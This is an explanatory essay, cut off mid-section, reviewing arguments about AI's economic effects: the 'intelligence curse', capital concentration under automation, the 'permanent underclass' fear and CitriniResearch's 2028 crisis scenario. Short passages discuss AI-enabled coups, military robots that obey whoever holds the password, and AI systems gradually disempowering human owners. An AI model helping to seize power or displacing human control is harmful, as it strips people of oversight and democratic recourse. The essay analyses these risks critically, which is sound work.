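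In the first part of the catastrophe, a few AI companies take over much of the economy. Governments fund them, exempt them from ordinary rules and guard their secrets. The companies buy up chip makers and energy suppliers. They can raise prices, since a business that has dismissed its staff can't easily stop using AI. They could bring a foreign country to a halt by withdrawing their systems. All this requires advanced AI to remain expensive to build. Carvalho became less sure of that in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that could compete with the best American ones.

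Carvalho thinks even cheap AI could destroy the dependence between classes that has held societies together. Feudal lords were often brutal, but they needed peasants, clerks, butchers and blacksmiths. Carvalho imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and hires cooks and gardeners, and the state taxes its profits, its purchases and its workers' wages. With advanced robots, the family could convert the factory to make robots that clean the house and grow food on the family's land. The family would live well without buying or selling anything, so GDP could shrink while the family grew richer, and the state would have no transactions to tax.

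This family is hard to reconcile with another part of the same paper. As Carvalho points out, one company in Taiwan makes 92% of the world's most advanced chips, using equipment that only one Dutch company can supply. The family would have to buy such chips, so although wealthy people might need far fewer other people than they do now, they would still need a great deal from one another. The state could tax the chip purchases, the land and the robots.

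Carvalho also fears that people will become less capable. In 2023, a Google DeepMind system that had performed like an average entrant in programming contests improved enough to beat 85% of entrants. A student who hears this may decide not to learn programming. If enough students do the same, the next year's entrants will be weaker, and the same AI might beat 95% of them. Employers would then have more reason to automate, and young people would have fewer skilled colleagues to learn from. Carvalho also gives some evidence against this. Human Go players got better by studying the moves of the AI that had beaten them, and in 2023 one of them beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. But the same may not happen in programming, because most people learn it for a salary, while Go players compete for enjoyment and glory.

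If this goes badly enough, Carvalho expects no AI-driven boom, because most people would be too poor and unskilled to take part in it. In the worst case, the elite lets most of humanity die.

### Could voters simply tax capital?

The strongest objection to the intelligence curse is that people without jobs can still vote, and they could vote to tax the owners of AI and share the proceeds. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and the government takes a third of them, or 20% of national income. If wages fell to 10% of national income, a tax of about 22% on the other 90% would raise the same amount. If AI also made the country much richer, a lower rate would be enough.

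People without work would also be a majority of voters, so politicians would need their support to win elections. Drago and Laine include voting among the reasons the powerful care about people, and they accept that a stable, effective democracy can overrule the interests of capital. Their claim that powerful actors will have no incentive to care about ordinary people is therefore too strong for a country with fair elections, unless they can explain why elections would stop working.

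Taxing capital is harder than taxing wages. By Carvalho's account, France raised its top income tax rates steeply in 2013 and gave up a year later, after high earners left and the tax raised little money. A multinational can own its software through a subsidiary in a tax haven and charge its other branches for using it, so that hardly any profit appears where taxes are high. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes AI to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that spends the money on better AI. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that the taxes that fund modern governments may become irrelevant one after another. In one stage they describe, AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use up a growing share of its resources, which would leave less human spending for consumption taxes to draw on.

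Taxation is still possible. Companies can move their profits to another country much more easily than a finished data centre and its power supply, so a government could tax the building, the chips or the electricity. Governments could also agree on minimum rates so that no country gains by undercutting the others.

The more serious reply is that a law lasts only as long as someone has the power to enforce it. A president who loses an election today and refuses to leave can stay only if soldiers, police officers, judges and tax collectors cooperate. Many of them may refuse, and workers can shut down the economy in protest. Constitutions work in large part because people can resist in these ways, though most of this isn't written into them. A president with an automated army and civil service would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

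Drago and Laine don't know whether automation would make coups easier or harder. A plotter would need fewer accomplices, but a government could also control its machines more tightly than its soldiers, because it could write the machines' permissions into software. Carvalho cites research on local governments in China, which responded to unrest by buying facial recognition systems and then had fewer protests.

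The outcome depends on whom the machines obey. A robot soldier that refuses illegal orders might protect an election better than a human soldier, who can be frightened or bribed, but a robot that obeys whoever has the password would offer no protection. Engineers and legislators could choose robots that refuse illegal orders, and this would be easier while politicians still need human soldiers.

Democracy could also decay without a coup. In Carvalho's account, a government that loses its tax revenue from wages has to negotiate with AI companies over new taxes, and the companies gain influence over how it spends the money. They can also pay for lobbying, political donations and campaigns to persuade the public. Elections would continue, but voters would find it harder to get the taxes they voted for.

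Another reader of *The Intelligence Curse* thought AI-assisted coups, lobbying and propaganda were much more likely to take power from people than the slow effects of economic incentives. Laine replied that incentives work faster when technology changes faster, and that their effects can appear suddenly in a crisis, as when the world wars reshaped industrial states. Laine added that leaders can also see where the incentives lead and act early. The reader answered that all of this applies equally to coups. Laine had also argued, plausibly, that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role. But the reader's point still matters for deciding what to do first, because limits on who can command military AI would do more to prevent a coup next year than better tools for office workers would.

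### Avert, diffuse, democratize

Drago and Laine propose a remedy in three parts, each meant to break a different link in the chain.

Drago and Laine want to avert catastrophes because one might frighten governments into putting all advanced AI under a single authority. If terrorists used AI to cause a pandemic, voters might welcome such a step, but whoever ran the authority would then control most of the economy's income. To reduce the danger without centralising AI, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing wastewater for new diseases, rewriting insecure software, and researching how to keep AI systems under control. Governments would fund this work the way the United States funded Covid vaccines. Reducing the danger also makes the second part of their plan safer, because spreading powerful AI widely gives it to criminals as well.

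Diffusing AI is meant to keep people useful. If a person working with AI does better than AI alone, firms will keep hiring people and states will still gain from educating them. Drago and Laine therefore want companies to build tools that help workers instead of agents that replace them. Cheap and open models would also help, because a system that costs $20,000 a year is a bargain for an employer replacing a skilled worker, but most individuals can't afford one to start a business. In April 2025, they expected that people would still add something to what AI can do alone for at least a few years, and thought the right technology could extend that period.

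Later, everyone would have AI agents trained on their own knowledge and judgement. The agents would earn money for their owners, and the state would depend on its citizens again because it would tax that income. Drago has since co-founded a company, Workshop Labs, and has also described its approach to protecting users' privacy to the Future of Life Institute.

This long-term plan has a weakness. A business would pay for someone's personal agent only if that person's knowledge added something a standard agent lacked. Once AI has better judgement than its owner, the income comes from owning the agent, and a company that owns a million agents would earn far more than a person who owns one. Drago and Laine admit that helping people work alongside AI won't last forever, but they hope it will last long enough for many people to acquire a share of the AI economy.

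Democratizing institutions is meant to prevent the last step, in which people who have lost economic leverage are neglected. Drago and Laine want stricter rules on campaign money and corruption, and AI tools that let citizens track which companies lobbied for a law. Courts and legislatures would have to work faster, because a president assisted by AI could otherwise act before they could respond. Drago and Laine also suggest a public fund that owns part of highly automated companies and has to pay citizens a fixed share of its income, or a constitutional duty to meet everyone's basic needs.

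Carvalho recommends stronger competition policy, national AI systems for countries other than the United States, and choosing some legislators by lot from ordinary citizens. These legislators would owe nothing to campaign donors. They would lack experience, but this matters less if AI can supply the expertise.

Drago and Laine warn that institutional reforms won't be stable on their own, because the intelligence curse could weaken institutions while reformers are trying to fix them. Diffusion is supposed to give reformers time. A public fund would be much easier to win while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. Norway set up its oil fund under those conditions.

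## Late 2025: would automation freeze the distribution of wealth?

A public fund can pay every citizen an income, but it doesn't give people a way to move up in class. Rudolf Laine raised this concern in December 2024 in the essay "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition". A revised version became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, and the original also appeared on a forum as L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). Laine assumed that AI would take over nearly all paid work and that governments would support the people who lost their jobs. Even so, Laine thought people would probably stay in whatever class they occupied when AI arrived, and so would their children.

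### Money without talent

At present, rich people often struggle to turn money into results. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later and had less funding for most of its history, yet it has achieved far more. Laine attributes this to the difficulty of hiring the best people. Exceptional ability is rare, and investors can't easily recognise it in a field they don't know. Many people who have it also care more about their own projects than about a salary.

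An AI system can be as good as a star researcher, work on whatever its customer chooses, and run in as many copies as customers will pay for. Someone with $10,000 could hire the same AI as a fund with $10 billion, but the fund could try a million times as many ideas. Today the person with $10,000 sometimes beats the fund by having a better idea, but that stops working once the AI has better ideas than either of them.

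Laine considers the usual ways outsiders rise. Venture capital funds could finance hundreds of AI-run start-ups without looking for human founders. Scientists would lose their chance early, because AI learns fastest where answers are easy to check. Politics might stay open longest, since most voters probably want a human to do the job. Laine doubts that governments would redistribute much wealth, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes past large reductions in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

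In the best case, Laine expects a society like a much richer and more static Norway, where everybody lives well and important people owe their position to connections, such as an uncle who once worked at OpenAI. In a worse case, the people who owned capital at the right moment become a permanent aristocracy. Inequality between people was the part of the essay that caught on. Laine later added a note saying that many readers had taken it to be the main concern, when the essay was meant to be about humanity's position as a whole.

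### Piketty's argument, with robots

Trammell and Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century* on 29 December 2025. The title refers to a 2013 book by the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth keeps concentrating unless something like a war interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

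They compare capital to water in a desert. If a few families own all the oases, they can charge a lot for water. If every family digs new wells, the price falls so far that their combined income shrinks, and everyone else benefits. Machines have worked in much the same way, because a third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands, but robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were.

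The elasticity of substitution, written σ, determines which of these happens. In the standard formula, if technology stays the same, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income changes in proportion to

(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K/L is the amount of capital per worker. Suppose capital starts with 40% of national income:

| Capital per worker | Capital's share if σ = 0.5 | Capital's share if σ = 2 |
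|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 40% | 40% |
| 4 times as much | 14% | 57% |
| 100 times as much | under 1% | 87% |

Wages can still rise in the right-hand column. With four times as much capital per worker, the same formula gives 40% higher pay, even though labour's share has dropped from 60% to 43%.

Trammell and Patel have good evidence that σ has been below 1. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result very robust for the United States. Inventors also mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. The evidence for a future σ above 1 is weaker, because nobody has observed an economy in which machines can run and build other machines without people.

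Trammell and Patel's prediction depends on customers accepting the machine-made version as a reasonable substitute for most things, as well as on engineering. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell discuss a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. If people spend a growing share of their money on human teachers, nurses and musicians as machine-made goods get cheaper, labour could keep a large share of income.

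The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share, but disputes that the share must approach 100%. Albrecht argues that this would happen only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task or if capital grew without limit. Capital keeps growing only while investors earn enough to make another machine worth buying. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, mostly because better models replace it, and savers want a 3% return after that loss, a new machine must earn 33% a year. Once returns fall below that, capital stops growing, and its share might level off at 70% or 80%.

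The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, thought this missed the point of a thought experiment in which machines have already replaced all labour. Albrecht's distinction is still useful for any decades before then. But people who start with nothing could lose the chance to build wealth long before capital's share of national income reaches 100%. If that share rose from 40% to 80%, wages would fall from 60% to 20%, and people who rely on them would have a third as large a share of national income to save from.

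Garett Jones, another economist, suggested that AI might become as plentiful as air, so that nobody could charge for it and capital's share would fall to zero. Zvi replied that if AI can do everything a worker does, free AI also makes the worker's labour worthless.

### Two households

A small example shows how wages keep the distribution of wealth from freezing. One household owns $1,000 and another owns $1,000,000. Neither has a job, and both earn 10% a year on their wealth and save half their income.

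After a year, the poorer household has earned $100 and saved $50, so it owns $1,050. The richer one has earned $100,000 and saved $50,000, so it owns $1,050,000, which is still 1,000 times as much. Over a century, both would become about 130 times as rich, and the ratio between them would stay the same.

Now give the poorer household $50 a year in wages. Its income is $150, it saves $75, and it ends the year with $1,075. The ratio falls to about 977. The table continues this for fifty years and adds some cases in which the richer household saves more or earns more:

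| Case | Ratio after 1 year | Ratio after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No wages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Poorer household earns $50 every year | 977 | 687 |
| Its $50 wage grows 5% a year | 977 | 457 |
| No wages, richer household saves 60% | 1,010 | 1,606 |
| No wages, richer household earns 12% | 1,010 | 1,606 |
| No wages, richer household does both | 1,021 | 2,820 |

A fixed wage helps less each year because it shrinks relative to the growing fortunes. The ratio in the second row never falls below about 667, however long the household works. A wage that grows as fast as wealth keeps closing the gap. So a job keeps people moving up only if its pay keeps pace with returns on capital.

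Trammell and Patel say that inequality would settle at a high level if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same share and earned the same return. They suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95 for income, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich also save a larger share or earn a higher return, inequality keeps growing, as in the last three rows of the table.

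Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save more and to have access to some of the best investments, which are closed to small investors. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, partly because outsiders find it hard to value secret technology. Listed shares are also unequally held, with the richest 1% of American households owning 54% and the poorer half owning 1%. Much of what poorer Americans own is housing, which they think will gain little from automation. The price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might be more useful in an automated economy because robots could cover it with solar panels.

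About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The example overstates their prospects, since a household with no wealth earns no return and has nothing to save unless someone gives it money.

Poor countries could also stop catching up with rich ones. They have been catching up by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive, but this won't work if nobody needs the workers. Selling oil or minerals would replace little of the lost growth, because natural resources earn only around 5% of the world's income.

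### Would the fortunes last?

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replied to Laine's essay with reasons why the distribution might not freeze. Inheritance could divide large fortunes, since if a tycoon leaves a fortune equally to four children and each of them does the same, every grandchild gets a sixteenth. Alexander also thought it pretty likely that governments would impose wealth taxes once voters no longer depended on entrepreneurs for economic growth.

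A universal basic income could also work like the wage in the example, if people saved some of it. Alexander imagined a $50,000 annual payment and an early boom in which investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who saved half the payment would have $25 million a year later. This would create a new gap between savers and spenders, and later between people who had lived through the boom and those born after it.

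Trammell and Patel think families will get better at stopping heirs from wasting or dividing a fortune. Some already use trusts that limit what descendants can spend, and an AI trustee might follow its instructions for centuries. Alexander also doubted that large families would break up concentrated wealth, because some plutocrats would choose to have few children. If one family keeps its fortune intact, that fortune can outgrow those of many families that don't.

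The more basic doubt is whether humans would remain the owners. Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that they probably wouldn't in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned everything at the start. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised the same objection in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. New technology creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would know better than people which to buy. An index fund solves this problem today, but only if it can buy a share of everything important. Zvi adds that courts and governments would have to respect human property claims forever, possibly over whole galaxies, and finds that hard to believe.

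### What a tax on capital would do

Trammell and Patel propose the same remedy as Piketty, a worldwide tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth. In the case where the richer household saves 60%, an annual tax of a little under 1% of its wealth would hold the ratio at 1,000 if it kept saving as before. They also want heavier taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones, since people tend to care less about money they leave behind than about money they will spend.

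The tax has to be global because investors can build their next factory somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then puts all new money in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this happens within a year. A country that refused to join could also grow so fast that the others would be afraid to punish it.

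Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax could hurt workers. If savers insist on 5% after tax and the government takes half of the return, an investment has to earn 10% before tax. Nobody builds the factories that would have earned 7%, and workers with less equipment earn lower wages. The harm is greater when capital can grow and move more freely, and Trammell and Patel's own forecast relies on capital doing both very easily.

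Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would slow growth. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much people still earn from work. A tax that lowers wages could easily leave a family worse off if wages are most of its income. Once wages have almost disappeared, the family has little pay to lose and gains whatever the government hands out. The tax could therefore suit a fully automated economy but be a bad one to pass today.

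Some economists prefer other taxes. Tom Holden argued that governments should tax consumption, not investment, because how much people consume is what matters. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agreed that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. But if large investors earn higher returns than small ones, nearly all capital would still end up with a few owners, and Trammell and Patel worry about the power this would give them. Taxing land and minerals would not drive capital abroad, but they account for only 5% of income, which is too small a tax base.

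### The "permanent underclass"

People in Silicon Valley were joking about having only a few years to escape the "permanent underclass". In a 2025 New Yorker article, Kyle Chayka described the phrase as an online joke that reflected a sincere fear. Trammell and Patel's essay similarly advised anyone who wants their heirs to own a real share of the future to "start accumulating capital as early as possible" and take unusually large risks, though most people who do so will go broke.

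The phrase "permanent underclass" reached a wider public on 30 April 2026 through a New York Times essay by the journalist Jasmine Sun. The theory behind it, as Sun (2026) explains in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, is that people have a short time to build wealth before machines can replace all labour, after which everyone will be stuck in their current class and those without capital will live on welfare. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder, told Sun that the year was a "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

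Sun writes that most economists and AI experts don't expect this, and calls an underclass a policy choice. But experts disagree about the long run. Anton Korinek thinks no human job is safe once AI can do everything better. David Autor expects new industries to employ people, as airlines came to employ flight attendants.

The fear may speed up the automation people are afraid of. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Sun that people take jobs at AI companies they find distasteful because they expect few other chances to make money. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a later interview with Sun, also says that one motive of AI researchers is to secure their own future.

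Alexander made fun of the idea around New Year 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post aimed at well-off people in the technology industry. Alexander thought AI would most likely bring either annihilation or plenty for everyone, with only a "tiny shoreline" of futures in between where oligarchs own everything. He joked that even in those futures, the worst outcome would be owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei, of Anthropic, has promised to give away 10% of his wealth.

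Readers objected, and Alexander restated the argument more soberly in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold and the stock market grows with it, $25,000 in shares becomes $2.5 million. People without shares could live as well as they do now if others gave them 1% of the new wealth. Americans redistribute about 25% of income through government and another 2% through charity.

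This is a good answer to the fear of absolute poverty, as long as the growth happens. But at 10% a year, a hundredfold increase takes 48 years. Alexander accepts that workers in the first industries to automate could have a very bad time before then. He calls their suffering temporary, but for someone who loses a career at 35, it could last for the rest of their working life. Another weakness, shared with *A History of the Future*, is that the 1% has to come from people who may no longer need anything in return.

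The conservative magazine City Journal attacked the idea on different grounds in *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*. The article predicts that AI won't cause mass unemployment, because human wants are unlimited and people will always find new work. In the 1980s, it recalls, "underclass" referred to poor people who lived on welfare although they could work, in places with high crime and drug abuse. It warns that a basic income or job guarantee adopted in a panic would discourage people from working and recreate that underclass.

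Its warning about welfare makes most sense if its forecast about jobs is right. Paying people to stay at home loses useful work when employers want workers, but there is little work to discourage if machines do everything more cheaply. Even if people's wants are unlimited, that doesn't settle the forecast, since machines might satisfy the new wants too. A slow transition is harder to judge, because the same payment would go to people who can't find work and people who could.

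A boom that made everyone a hundred times richer would not reduce relative poverty. The poorer household's $1,000 would become $100,000 and the richer household's $1,000,000 would become $100 million, so the richer household would still have 1,000 times as much. Alexander concedes that such gaps could be permanent but thinks they would mostly hurt people's pride. Zvi would happily accept a thousand times more wealth and no ageing while other people own galaxies, but he takes seriously the worry that the rich will turn money into political power. If the rich can buy newspapers and fund candidates, the gap matters even to people who have everything they need.

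## February 2026: the Citrini scenario of an economic crisis in 2028

Most of the argument about a permanent underclass assumes that AI will make the economy much richer, and concerns who will own the gains. On 22 February 2026, CitriniResearch published a scenario in which AI meets every expectation but the economy collapses because too many well-paid people have lost their jobs. In the preface, CitriniResearch asks investors who have bet on AI what happens if they are right and "that's actually bearish", meaning bad for share prices.

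CitriniResearch is an investment research firm founded by James van Geelen, a former Los Angeles paramedic. He was already warning of trouble for office workers in April 2025, according to *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His co-author, Alap Shah, runs an investment fund. Shah supplied the question and wrote two companion essays, while CitriniResearch wrote the memo.

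Van Geelen gave the scenario a chance of "maybe 10, 15 percent" in a Bloomberg podcast interview, transcribed in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). He said he wrote it because investors should be most uncomfortable when they can't imagine how things might go wrong. Shah has a commercial interest in the subject, since he also heads Littlebird, which sells the kind of AI agent that causes much of the damage in the memo (eFinancialCareers, *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*). Van Geelen seems to have had less to gain. According to Oninvest, he told reporters that his firm's benchmark portfolio wasn't designed for such a crisis and that he hadn't expected share prices to fall when the memo came out.

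The memo looks back from 30 June 2028 on these events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Customers force software companies to cut prices, and office layoffs begin |
| October 2026 | The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, peaks near 8,000 |
| Early 2027 | AI shopping agents undercut companies that live on fees and habit |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The economy is in recession |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Software companies default on loans from private funds |
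| November 2027 | Financial markets crash |
| First half of 2028 | Homeowners with excellent credit start to miss mortgage payments |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak, and the labour share is 46%, down from 56% in 2024 |

The table has six main events, not counting the market peak and the closing figures, and political deadlock makes a seventh. For all seven to have a 10 to 15% chance of happening, each would have to be about 72 to 76% likely once the earlier ones had happened. That is high for some of them, so van Geelen's estimate makes more sense as the chance of a crisis of this general kind.

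### Cheaper software and fewer users

The story starts with real AI coding tools, which improved sharply in late 2025. A competent developer can use them to copy the main functions of a typical business program in a few weeks. A manager who pays $500,000 a year for such a program starts to wonder whether the company could build its own.

A company can get a lower price from a software supplier by threatening to replace its product, even if it never builds a replacement. In one of the memo's anecdotes, a software salesperson expects to raise a customer's price by 5%. The customer has been talking to OpenAI about replacing the product, and gets a 30% discount instead. On a $500,000 contract, the supplier would receive $350,000 rather than $525,000.

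Software companies also lose users. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, charges for each employee who uses it, so customers that cut 15% of their staff cancel 15% of their licences. A supplier that gives a 30% discount and loses 15% of its users keeps about 60% of its revenue. In the memo, ServiceNow lays off 15% of its own workforce in October 2026 and spends the savings on AI. Those employees used software too, so other suppliers lose licences. The cycle can therefore begin inside the software industry, before consumer spending falls.

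CitriniResearch contrasts this with Kodak and Blockbuster, which resisted new technology and slowly died. Software companies whose shares have fallen by 40 to 60% are under too much pressure to resist. In *A History of the Future*, companies keep idle staff for years because their profits are comfortable. In CitriniResearch's 2026, companies outside software make record profits but still face pressure to cut staff, mainly from investors, who bid up the shares of companies that do.

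India suffers early, as in Laine's story. Its software and outsourcing companies export more than $200 billion of services a year because Indian developers cost much less than American ones. But an AI coding agent now costs little more than its electricity, so customers cancel contracts. The rupee loses 18% against the dollar in four months, and by early 2028 the government is in talks with the International Monetary Fund. eFinancialCareers noted that most of Littlebird's developers work in India.

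### Agents that shop around

In the memo, every major AI assistant can shop for its user by early 2027, and does so in the background without waiting for instructions. These agents reduce what CitriniResearch calls friction, the limits of time, patience and attention that let companies charge more than they otherwise could.

Insurers, for example, earn 15 to 20% of their premiums from customers who renew without checking other offers. In the scenario, AI agents check for them every year. Commissions for home buyers' real estate agents fall from 2.5 to 3% of the price to less than 1%. The food delivery company DoorDash depends on customers opening the app they already have, but developers launch dozens of rivals that pass 90 to 95% of the delivery fee to the driver, and AI agents compare them for every meal.

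The agents then switch from cards to stablecoins to avoid the 2 to 3% fee that merchants pay on card transactions. Stablecoins are digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, and sending them costs a fraction of a cent. Shares fall in Mastercard, American Express and banks that earn most of their money from cards.

Lower fees also leave customers with more money to spend, as Lichtenberg objected. In the memo, the economy suffers because jobs and investments depended on those fees. The memo describes much of what people called relationships as "friction with a friendly face", but Lichtenberg thought CitriniResearch underestimated how much people want trust and human contact from a financial adviser or travel planner.

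The scenario requires extremely fast adoption of AI. In it, the median American's daily AI use rises tenfold between the end of 2026 and March 2027. Van Geelen defended such speeds by comparing AI to the spellchecker, which spread quickly because it arrived inside word processors that people already had. He added that AI could keep doing more for each user even after the number of users levelled off.

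The comparison with a spellchecker works well for features that give advice, but less well for agents that can spend a user's money or take sales away from companies. People may hesitate to let an agent choose their insurance, and companies that profit from friction have good reason to block agents from their websites and apps.

### The displacement spiral

CitriniResearch calls the central mechanism the human intelligence displacement spiral. AI improves, so companies lay off workers. Those workers spend less, so the companies that sell to them earn less. To protect their profits, these companies buy more AI and lay off more workers. CitriniResearch calls this a negative feedback loop, but in engineering terms it is a positive one, because each round strengthens the next.

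An ordinary recession tends to correct itself. If builders put up too many houses, they stop building until buyers need more, and falling interest rates help them start again. CitriniResearch sees no such correction in the displacement spiral, because AI keeps improving even when shops are doing badly.

Companies might keep buying AI even when their sales fall, because it can cut their costs. CitriniResearch's example company spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI. When it moves to $70 million and $20 million, its AI bill quadruples but its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. A recession makes such savings more attractive, so AI suppliers prosper in the scenario while their customers lose customers of their own. The largest cloud companies still spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, and Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment,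 do very well.

This explains why falling sales wouldn't stop the spiral, but it doesn't show how strong it is. If 100 layoffs reduce spending enough to cause 50 more, which cause 25 more, and so on, the total approaches 200 and the process dies out. If 100 layoffs cause 110 more, the process keeps growing until something else stops it. CitriniResearch never estimates how many further layoffs each layoff causes. A weak spiral could still do great harm if better AI kept setting off new layoffs, but then the damage would depend mostly on how fast companies adopted AI.

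Van Geelen said that in two years the time AI agents could work alone had grown from two minutes to between eight and sixteen hours, which means it doubled about every three months. At the same pace, an agent in June 2028 could handle a project that takes a person more than two years. The agents in the memo handle projects of "many weeks", so they are less advanced than van Geelen's trend implies. The memo makes a bolder assumption about companies, which it expects to reorganise almost as fast as AI improves.

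People who lose their jobs might also find new ones. When cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for twenty years. CitriniResearch answers that every new job created by earlier technology needed a person to do it, while AI is improving at the jobs people would move to. According to *The Compact Is the Cage*, a critical Substack reply to Shah, Shah's companion essays argue, much as Carvalho does, that workers have no higher tier of jobs left to move into.

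Office layoffs could reduce the pay of people whose own work AI can't yet do, because laid-off workers can still take lower-paid jobs. In the memo, a product manager at Salesforce who earned $180,000 loses her job, searches for six months, and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Hundreds of thousands of people do something similar, which lowers pay for those already driving or waiting tables. Then self-driving cars begin to take the driving jobs.

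In the scenario, the official statistics look excellent for a while, with output per hour growing faster than at any time since the 1950s. CitriniResearch calls much of this output Ghost GDP because it is counted in national accounts but does not reach households as income. In its example, one cluster of AI chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. If those workers earned $100,000 each, replacing them would remove $1 billion a year in wages that they could have spent on rent, lunches and haircuts. Critics soon pointed out that somebody still receives the income from the chips, so the argument holds only if the owners spend much less of it than the workers did.

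### Why spending falls late

Office workers are also unusually important customers. According to CitriniResearch, they hold half of American jobs but account for about three quarters of discretionary spending, such as holidays and restaurant meals. The top tenth of earners do more than half of all consumer spending. CitriniResearch estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would reduce discretionary spending by 3 to 4%. For the drop to be that large, workers who kept their jobs would also have to cut back out of fear.

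A factory worker with no savings has to spend less the week after a layoff, but high earners can maintain their spending from savings for two or three quarters. A family that spends $9,000 a month and has $60,000 in the bank can keep that up for more than six months without any income. If the layoff comes in January, the restaurants the family visits may not lose its business until late July.

By then, the family may have stopped believing that the old salary will return. People who expect to be out of work for a short time can draw on savings, but ordinary savings can't cover a permanent fall from $180,000 to $45,000. This could explain why CitriniResearch expects spending to fall further as well as later, even though high earners usually have a low marginal propensity to consume.

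The delay is dangerous because governments and investors react to statistics. In the memo, people who still have jobs are saving more by February 2027, and the economy is in recession by the second quarter. Investors accept that something is wrong only after new claims for unemployment benefit jump to 487,000 in the third quarter.

This order of events is odd, because people usually claim unemployment benefit soon after losing a job, long before their savings run out. A wave of claims should therefore have come before the fall in spending. Severance pay might delay some claims, and people who quickly took gig work might make none. Even so, a government watching the number of claims would probably get more warning than CitriniResearch assumes.

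### From software loans to life insurance

The recession becomes a financial crisis through private credit, meaning loans to companies from investment funds instead of banks. Private credit grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to over $2.5 trillion by 2026. Much of the money went to software companies that private equity firms had bought with large loans, on the assumption that the companies' revenue would keep growing by around 15% a year.

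The CitriniResearch memo uses Zendesk, a real company that makes customer service software, as an example. Its current owners bought it in 2022 for $10.2 billion, partly with a $5 billion loan whose repayment depended on customers continuing to renew their subscriptions. In the scenario, AI agents solve customers' problems without Zendesk's product. In September 2027 the company breaks the terms of its loan, and lenders value the debt at 58 cents on the dollar.

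Other lenders have been slow to admit their losses. They lower the stated value of a loan from 100 cents on the dollar to 92 and then to 85, while the share prices of similar companies suggest it is worth about 50.

Executives in the memo have a reasonable case for calling the losses manageable. Software makes up only 7 to 13% of their firms' assets. Investors in these funds commit their money for seven to ten years, so they can't all demand it back at once, as depositors can in a bank run.

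But several of the firms that manage these funds also own life insurers. Apollo bought Athene, KKR bought Global Atlantic, and Brookfield bought American Equity. Households pay a life insurer for an annuity, a promise of regular income in retirement, and the insurer puts some of that money into the loans its parent company arranges. Much of the long-term money behind private credit is therefore people's retirement savings.

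A modest investment loss can be serious for an insurer. A hypothetical insurer has $100 of assets, including $10 of software loans, and owes its customers $92, which leaves a cushion of $8. If all the software loans fall to 58 cents on the dollar, as Zendesk's loan does, the insurer loses $4.20, more than half of its cushion.

In the memo, regulators require insurers in November 2027 to hold more capital against such loans. Insurers then have to raise money or sell assets when nobody wants to invest or buy. Forced sales lower the price of similar loans, which weakens other insurers. Many insurers have also passed some of their risk to related companies in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, so nobody can quickly work out who will bear the losses. Apollo's shares fall by 22% in two days, and a general crash follows.

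Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve chair in the memo, calls the system "a daisy chain of correlated bets on white collar productivity growth". If a software company's employees lose their jobs, the fund that lends to the company, the bank that gave them mortgages and the state that taxes their salaries all lose money, though the three seem to have made different bets.

The danger to household savings is less direct than the memo suggests. An insurer owes its annuity customers a fixed amount, so its owners lose money first, and customers are at risk only if the losses use up all of the owners' capital. The crash in the memo happens because investors fear that a life insurer might fail, although none does.

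### Mortgages that were sound when banks made them

Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes. Before 2008, banks lent to many people who could never afford to repay. The borrowers in this scenario have excellent credit records, stable jobs and a 20% deposit. Their loans were good when banks made them, but repayment depends on the borrower earning roughly the same income throughout a thirty-year mortgage.

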